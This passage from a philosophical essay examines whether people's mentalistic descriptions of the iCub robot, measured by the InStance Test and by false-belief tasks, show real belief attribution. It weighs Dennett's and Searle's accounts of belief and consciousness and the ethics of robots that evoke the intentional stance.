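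They think people predict and explain robots' behaviour by attributing mental states to them, without considering whether those states are real. They cite research in which people described a robot in mental terms but denied that it had a mind when asked directly. They knew of no evidence that beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real affect how people predict its behaviour. But they also note that very few studies had measured predictions, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think these beliefs have no effect.

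Datteri disagrees about what attributing a mental state means. As Thellman and colleagues explain, he defines it as believing that the robot has that state, so nobody can attribute a desire to iCub without an ontological commitment. People can say that the printer hates them without meaning it literally, but it is hard to see how they could believe it non-literally. He therefore separates what people say about a robot from what they believe about it, and distinguishes several attitudes that could lead people to say the same thing.

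Suppose five people each put the slider three-quarters of the way toward "iCub was trying to cheat", for a rating of 75:

| Attitude | What the person thinks |
|---|---|
| Realist | iCub really wanted to see the cards. |
| Eliminativist | iCub has no desires, but this sentence makes the better caption. |
| Reductionist | iCub has no desires as such, but its software was in a state that makes "trying to cheat" a reasonable description. |
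| Fictionalist | iCub wants to cheat in the story that the photographs tell, as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street in the novels. |
| Agnostic | I have no view on whether iCub has desires, but the sentence is a useful way to explain what it did. |

If they answered all 34 stories this way, they could all get the same InStance score. The fictionalist would be following the instructions especially closely, because participants have to choose the more plausible description of the story.

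The agnostic in this example uses mental terms much as Dennett's chess player does. Datteri classifies this use as a decision to accept something for a purpose, like accepting a premise for the sake of argument, not as a belief. So by his definition, the chess player attributes nothing to the computer. But in his 2026 argument about rationality, he says that someone can attribute beliefs from the intentional stance without thinking the system really has them. His disagreement with Thellman and Ziemke is therefore partly about what "attribute" means.

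There is also the factual question of whether people with different attitudes make different predictions. Suppose the five people play cards with the real iCub. The realist has a reason to hide their cards, but the fictionalist, who was describing a story, may not think of it. Datteri thinks that researchers who use the InStance Test rarely need to know whether participants mean their answers literally, but they do need to know which of these attitudes lies behind the score if they want to use it to predict how people will behave with the robot.

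Thellman and colleagues made a start on measuring the attitudes in their 2026 pilot study, which offered 66 people in Sweden three options:

| View | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| They have, or can have, thoughts and intentions | 3 people (4.5%) | 12 people (18.2%) |
| They lack, or cannot have, thoughts and intentions | 47 people (71.2%) | 34 people (51.5%) |
| I don't know | 16 people (24.2%) | 20 people (30.3%) |

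The realists mostly had future robots in mind. After answering 15 questions about the nature of thinking, nearly everyone kept their view on whether robots could in principle think, including 31 of the 34 who had denied it.

The participants did not take the InStance Test, but the figures suggest how to interpret it. In the 2019 study, the story with the highest rating averaged 78. If realists were as rare in that sample as in this one, there were far too few of them to have given most of the mentalistic answers. Most people who choose a mentalistic sentence probably do not believe that iCub has the mental state in question. This supports Thellman and Ziemke's view of how people talk about robots. The comparison is rough, though, because participants in one study answered questions about robots in general, while those in the other judged a particular robot in a staged scene.

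### Asking what the robot will do next

In 2019, Thellman and Ziemke proposed that researchers measure people's predictions of a robot's behaviour and make sure that these are based on specific mental states people attribute to it. Their preferred method was the false-belief task, with a robot as the character who holds the belief. A participant can predict the robot's behaviour from the facts alone if its belief is true, but a false belief leads to a different prediction than the facts do.

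In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) tried this with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Someone put a ball in one of two baskets, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before either arm moved.

With an opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm chose the one on the side where the ball had been. They knew that the ball had moved, but apparently expected the robot not to know. With a transparent curtain, only four of the ten who looked at an arm chose that one, which suggests that people were unsure whether the robot could see through the curtain. These numbers are small because each version had 30 participants and most of them did not look at either arm in time.

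In a third version, the baskets made distinctive noises, so a person behind the opaque curtain could have heard the ball move. The researchers conclude that participants expected the robot to hear it. But they report that all eight people who looked at an arm chose the side where the ball had been. By their own scoring, that means the opposite, so either the figure or the conclusion must be wrong.

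Participants also learned from experience. When the robot turned out to see through the opaque curtain, or not to see through the transparent one, only 26% of predictions were correct on the first trial. Accuracy rose to 64% on the second trial and stayed around 70% after that. Telling people beforehand what the robot could perceive clearly improved predictions only for the opaque curtain.

This is closer to Dennett's procedure than choosing between two captions, because participants had to work out what the robot believed and what it would do as a result. But they could also have used the design stance. A machine that stores the ball's last observed position would also point to the wrong basket, and someone could predict this without thinking of the robot as rational.

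A better test could build on the card game. Suppose participants see iCub lean to its left while the other player is distracted. The player then puts up a small screen that blocks the view from the left but not from the right, and participants predict what iCub will do the next time he looks away. People who think it lost its balance have no reason to expect another lean. Those who think it follows a fixed rule should expect it to lean left again. Those who think it wants to see the cards and acts sensibly should expect it to lean right. In another version, the player could move the screen to the right while iCub's eyes are closed. People who take its beliefs into account should then expect it to lean right first, even though the screen now blocks that side.

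An engineer who knew iCub's software could make all these predictions from the design stance, but few participants would know enough. Researchers could also ask people to explain their predictions, and then ask whether they think iCub really wanted to see the cards. To find out which stance people take, researchers should score which explanation the predictions fit, not whether the predictions are correct, because someone who wrongly thinks that a robot can see through a curtain may still be taking the intentional stance toward it.

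Asking for predictions would also show how much the wording of an explanation matters. Researchers could use the platform that Pisaneschi and colleagues built to describe the same behaviour mentalistically to one group, teleologically to another and mechanistically to a third, then ask each group what the robot will do when something blocks its path. If all three groups expected the same thing, the mentalistic description would have changed how people talk about the robot but not how they predict its behaviour.

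## What attributing a mind to iCub shows about robots and about people

Suppose that better tests showed that most people do predict iCub's behaviour from the beliefs and desires they ascribe to it. It would then be tempting to draw a conclusion about the robot itself:

1. People explain and predict what iCub does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.
2. According to Dennett, anything that people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.
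3. Therefore, iCub really has beliefs and desires.

The Genoa group does not make this argument, and Schellen and Wykowska deny that social robots have beliefs in the everyday sense. But the second premise is close to what Dennett believed, so if the argument fails, the mistake is probably in another part of it.

### Popular explanations and successful predictions

In *True Believers*, Dennett required that the intentional strategy predict a system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously", meaning correctly and over a wide range of behaviour. He wrote that people are free to take the stance toward anything, but that how well it works is an objective fact. The InStance Test measures which explanation people prefer. Even a test that asked people what iCub will do next would only show what they expect, unless someone checked whether iCub did it.

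Dennett used astrology to show that the popularity of an explanation does not establish that it predicts behaviour. If horoscopes predicted what some people did, we could call those people "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) added that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them. An InStance score measures how readily people accept mentalistic explanations of iCub, not whether those explanations successfully predict what it does.

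In the gaze-cueing experiments, a participant who thought that iCub wanted to show them the letter should have bet that it would appear on the screen iCub looked at. In most of the experiments, they would have won half the time, no better than chance. When the letter appeared on that screen in only a quarter of the trials, they would have lost three bets out of four.

A correct prediction may not justify attributing beliefs and desires to something if we could already make that prediction without them. Dennett imagined someone saying that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that, and the speaker chose the belief and desire to fit. Likewise, an experimenter who has programmed iCub to turn toward the left screen predicts nothing new by adding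 that it is curious about that screen.

Even if an engineer can explain everything iCub does, it doesn't follow that iCub has no beliefs. Dennett imagined Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the motion of every particle. In his example, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by working out every turn and near-collision along the way. Dennett argued that if the Martians never noticed that the listener's shortcut works, they would be missing a real pattern in the world.

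*Real Patterns* explains more exactly what makes a pattern real. Dennett printed several grids of 900 black and white dots, each showing five black bars with some of the dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Saying "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then listing the exceptions usually takes fewer, unless so many dots are wrong that the list of exceptions cancels the saving. In Dennett's sense, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if no one has thought of that description. The description can also leave out the exceptions and accept some errors, as people do when they predict one another.

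By this standard, ascribing beliefs to iCub probably doesn't capture much during a typical experiment. A few beliefs and desires can summarise many of the different things a person might do on the way home with a bottle of wine. But "look at the participant, then turn to a randomly chosen screen" is already a short and accurate description of what iCub does in the gaze task. Adding a desire to share information would make the description longer and its predictions less accurate.

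### How much of a believer iCub could be

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has a few very simple beliefs, but not that they are about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different equipment. He then imagined giving it eyes that could recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, fewer other jobs would suit it, and it would make more sense to say that its beliefs are about the temperature of its particular room. He saw a long scale from thermostats to people, with no "magic moment" at which a machine starts to represent the world.

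The iCub that watched films with participants was close to the thermostat's end of this scale, at least in its responses to the films. The experimenters had programmed it to laugh at the climax of a particular clip, and only that timing connected the laugh to the film. If someone had secretly replaced the clip with a weather forecast, the robot would presumably have laughed at the same moment.

iCub used its cameras to find the participant's eyes, so its gaze depended on where the person actually was. On Dennett's view, this makes it slightly more reasonable to attribute to iCub a belief about where a face is than an opinion of the film, though participants may well have found its laugh more convincing than its gaze.

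For Dennett, whether iCub has beliefs depends on what it can do with a given program, so the answer may change when someone installs a new one. An iCub that could find things out for itself and use what it learned in many different situations would be a better candidate for having beliefs, even if everyone who met it explained its behavior mechanistically.

### A thirsty lawn

The American philosopher John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, rejected Dennett's criterion altogether. His argument concerns intentionality, the philosophical term for the way in which mental states are about something, as thirst involves a desire for a drink. (Doing something intentionally, or on purpose, is a different matter.) Searle compared three sentences:

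| Sentence | Kind of intentionality |
|---|---|
| "I am now thirsty" | Intrinsic: the speaker really has a mental state |
| "My lawn is thirsty" | "As if": the lawn only behaves in some ways as if it had one |
| The French for "I am very thirsty" | Derived: the words have a real meaning, which they get from the people who use them |

Searle considered it harmless to say that a lawn is thirsty or that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, as long as nobody takes it literally. On his view, saying that iCub wants to cheat at cards would be figurative in the same way. The robot's recorded greeting would be a different case, because "What is your name?" really is a question, although its meaning comes from the people who wrote, spoke and understood it.

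Searle argued that without this distinction, everything would have a mind, since even a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and followed a rule about how fast to get there. He also quoted a pharmacology article that called the gut "highly intelligent" and credited it with decision making. He doubted that anyone could seriously put the gut's decisions on a par with the brain's.

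Dennett's remarks about the lectern also answer the example of the stone. The law of falling bodies already predicts that the stone will fall, so attributing to it a desire to reach the centre of the earth adds nothing. The gut is a harder case, because talking about what it senses and decides may help people predict what it will do. Dennett could accept that the gut has a few very simple belief-like states, as a thermostat does. Searle thinks a theory that leads to this conclusion is wrong.

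Dennett and Searle would therefore disagree about a future iCub that people could predict as well as they predict one another. Searle held that behaviour is evidence of a mind only because we know something about its causes, and a robot's motors and software are very different from the brain of a person or a dog. But we can't draw conclusions about iCub's beliefs from InStance scores on either view, because Dennett required successful prediction and Searle thought that the number of people who use a figure of speech doesn't make it literally true.

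### Belief without experience

Meeting Dennett's criterion would not settle whether iCub has experiences. A thermostat can have a minimal belief, in Dennett's sense, that the room is too cold without feeling cold. Rosenthal points out in *Seeming to Seem* that we can use the intentional stance to identify other people's mental states whether or not those states are conscious. He thinks this conflicts with Dennett's theory of consciousness, which rules out mental states that people do not believe they are in.

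Searle closely linked understanding to consciousness. For him, "I am thirsty" is true because the speaker has a conscious feeling of thirst. His best-known argument describes someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject the link between understanding and consciousness could think that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot is conscious without understanding language.

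Dennett did not think that a theory of belief was already a theory of consciousness. In *An overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), he said he dealt with intentionality first because it is more fundamental, then built his account of consciousness on it. He resisted the idea that consciousness would remain unexplained after someone had explained everything a conscious being can do. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, he compared this idea to vitalism, the old belief that living things contain a special life force. A vitalist might tell biologists that reproduction, development and growth are the easy problems, and that life itself is the hard one. But once biologists have explained everything living organisms do, there is no further ingredient to look for. Dennett expected consciousness to turn out the same way.

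This comparison does not settle the matter. An observer can watch an organism reproduce and grow, so an explanation of how it does so can be complete. Many philosophers think pain is different, because a full account of why someone winces and pulls their hand away still seems to leave out how the pain feels. Dennett replied, in effect, that people once had the same impression about life.

In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) saw no barrier in principle to conscious robots. He wrote that the best reason to think they are possible is that people are conscious and are themselves "a sort of robot". He rejected the objections that consciousness needs an immaterial soul, that only living tissue could produce it, and that nothing manufactured could have it. He took more seriously the possibility that robots will always be too simple, since a human body has trillions of parts,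 but he considered this a practical obstacle, and his own doubts were mainly about cost.

Dennett was then helping with Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its designers planned to give it a long artificial infancy in which it would learn from experience. They also planned to make it "want" to keep its "mother," played by a graduate student, in face-to-face view, and work hard to stop her turning away. In the gaze experiments, iCub looked at a preset point when its software failed to find a face. By Dennett's reasoning, the case against iCub's being conscious is that it can do so little of what conscious beings do, not that it is made of metal and plastic.

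### The same robot with different scores

InStance scores seem to mostly reflect the people giving them rather than the robot. The scores vary with the scene, the observer's profession and what has just happened between the observer and the robot, even though, as Marchesi and colleagues observed in 2019, the robot was the same in every photo story.

By a rough estimate from that study's published figures, about 14% of the variance in the ratings came from differences between the stories, and about 11% came from some people giving more mentalistic answers about iCub than others across the whole test. The remaining three-quarters came from particular people's reactions to particular stories, mixed with chance. The estimate uses the spread of the 34 story averages, the spread of people's scores and the alpha of 0.83.

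iCub's body was the same in all the stories, but its behaviour differed, and Dennett's criterion concerns behaviour. The sociable and mechanical robots in the film study also shared a body but ran different programs. People who gave more mentalistic explanations after meeting the sociable one may have been responding to a real difference, even if they misunderstood its cause.

The comparison between therapists and roboticists avoids this problem because both groups judged the same photographs. The study was small, but its design makes it suitable evidence that the scores depend partly on the observer.

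This still doesn't show that iCub has no mind, because people's perceptions of one another vary too. One interviewer may find a job applicant sincere and another find her calculating, but she has a mind either way. Dennett's *Real Patterns* describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella so differently that Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argued that both interpretations could predict her behaviour equally well in the long run, with each observer treating his own mistakes as noise. He thought there might be no deeper fact about which interpretation gave her real beliefs, but he did not conclude that she had none.

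The comparison with Ella is imperfect. Brown and Jones disagree about which beliefs and desires she has, while people who take the InStance Test choose between mental and mechanical explanations. A closer parallel is an unresponsive hospital patient whose relatives think she is aware of what they say, while her doctors think she isn't. Their disagreement doesn't show that she is unaware. People would try to settle the question by checking whether she can follow instructions or by looking for signs of awareness in her brain activity, rather than by averaging the opinions of her relatives and doctors.

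The variation argument therefore supports only the conclusion that InStance scores, high or low, are poor evidence about whether iCub has a mind. Even if everyone scored 90, or everyone scored 10, researchers would still need to find out what the robot can do.

### Is it a Turing test?

In the 2019 paper, Marchesi and colleagues wrote that adopting the intentional stance toward artificial agents is "some form of the Turing test". They added that adopting the stance does not require the machine to have true intentionality, and that people may only treat robots as if they had mental states. These statements conflict if the Turing test is supposed to reveal whether a machine can think, but not if the researchers meant only that both tests measure how a machine affects people.

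The InStance Test is only partly like the Turing test, because a machine in the Turing test has to pass for a person, while everyone who takes the InStance Test can see that iCub is a robot.

Turing's judge can also ask any question and follow up a suspicious answer. A machine must therefore answer a wide range of unexpected questions well to pass, which is closer to Dennett's demand for success across many kinds of behaviour. People looking at three photographs of iCub cannot test their interpretation. For example, they might think it was cheating at cards, but they cannot hide the cards and see what it does next.

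Researchers who survey people about chatbot consciousness ask directly what they believe about a machine's experience. People can choose a mentalistic sentence about iCub without meaning it literally, so the two kinds of results are not interchangeable.

### Using a robot to study people

If the scores reveal more about people than about iCub, the robot may still be a useful scientific instrument. Wykowska argued in 2020 that robots can help researchers study human social cognition, the processes by which people understand and respond to one another. In their 2024 paper on methods, Marchesi and colleagues describe humanoid robots as "proxies" for human partners and compare them with the alternatives:

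| Method | Experimental control | Replicability | Likely relevance to real life | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures on a screen | Very high | Very high | Low | High |
| Virtual reality | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
| Humanoid robot | Very high | High | High | Low |
| Two people interacting | Medium to low | Low | Very high | Medium |

The main advantage of using a robot in experiments is that it combines control with physical presence. iCub can repeat a look as exactly as a face on a screen can, and it can also sit at a table with the participant and hand them a ball.

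Robots also let researchers separate factors that normally go together in people. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of culture. Actors in Italy and Singapore would probably differ in their gestures, facial expressions and eye contact, and could hardly suppress these differences. A robot can behave identically in both countries, or use one country's gestures in the other. Experimenters can also add eye contact to an otherwise identical movement and measure its effect.

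The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements, and the "high" rating for relevance to real life is the least certain. They acknowledge that people still perceive a robot as a robot. They say researchers need to know whether people ascribe mental states to robots before using robots to study how people reason about other minds. If people think about iCub differently than they do about humans, an experiment with iCub may show how they deal with robots but little about how they deal with other people.

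There are already signs of such differences. The preschool children who used a person's gaze to work out what she liked did not do this with a robot, and in several brain-scanning studies the response to a human opponent differed from the response to any machine. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, suggest that people can treat social robots both as designed objects and as agents because the robots are "interactive depictions". A child at a puppet show knows that a hand moves the crocodile but still shouts to warn the other puppets, and it would be risky to infer from this how the child would react to a real crocodile.

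One solution is to use the robot to find which features of an interaction matter, then test those features with human partners. For example, if eye contact strengthens gaze following with iCub, a smaller and less tightly controlled study could test whether it does the same with people. Not finding the effect would also be informative if the study was large enough to detect it.

A machine is sometimes more useful to researchers when people respond to it as they would to a person than when they respond differently. For example, intentional binding also occurred with a self-pressing button, which suggests that the effect does not depend on seeing another mind. This would be hard to discover using only human partners, because people almost inevitably see them as having minds.

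### Should robots evoke the stance?

Robots that evoke the intentional stance could be easier to work with, which was part of the InStance project's original motivation. Someone who sees that a care robot "wants" to pass through a doorway can step aside without knowing how its navigation software works.

Dennett came to worry about machines that evoke the stance too well. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) discusses an essay for *The Atlantic* in which Dennett compared artificial people to counterfeit money, because both undermine the trust society depends on. Dennett wrote that the inclination to take the stance toward anything that seems to talk sensibly is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". He wanted strict liability laws, which would hold companies responsible without proof of negligence or intent to harm.

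The results with iCub do not show the irresistible inclination Dennett wrote about. Even after meeting the sociable robot, people in Italy scored only slightly above the questionnaire's midpoint on average. But Dennett was writing about machines that converse fluently, and iCub spoke only a few recorded sentences. People may also find the intentional stance hard to resist while talking to a machine, then easily set it aside when they fill in a questionnaire later.

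Schliesser distinguishes taking the intentional stance toward something from treating it as a person, which is a moral or legal status. All persons are intentional systems in Dennett's sense, but so is a chess computer, and switching one off does not wrong it. History also shows that people can understand what others want and still treat them as things. Schliesser therefore thinks the danger comes from systems that companies design so that users will automatically treat them as persons. He also warns that fear of deception could lead governments to build a surveillance society to keep out systems that pass as people, which might damage trust too.

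The distinction helps with robots such as iCub, because a designer can make a robot's aims easy to read without suggesting that it has feelings or deserves loyalty. A robot that looks at a cup before reaching for it evokes the intentional stance and helps people predict what it will do. They can then check their prediction against what it does next. A robot that sighs when its owner leaves the room may make the owner feel guilty without helping them predict anything useful.

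The laughing iCub falls between these cases. Its laugh encouraged participants to expect it to understand other jokes, which it wouldn't have. This does little harm in a four-minute experiment, especially if the researchers explain the trick afterwards. In a robot sold as a companion for lonely people, the same laugh could lead someone to confide in the robot or rely on it to notice when they are unwell.
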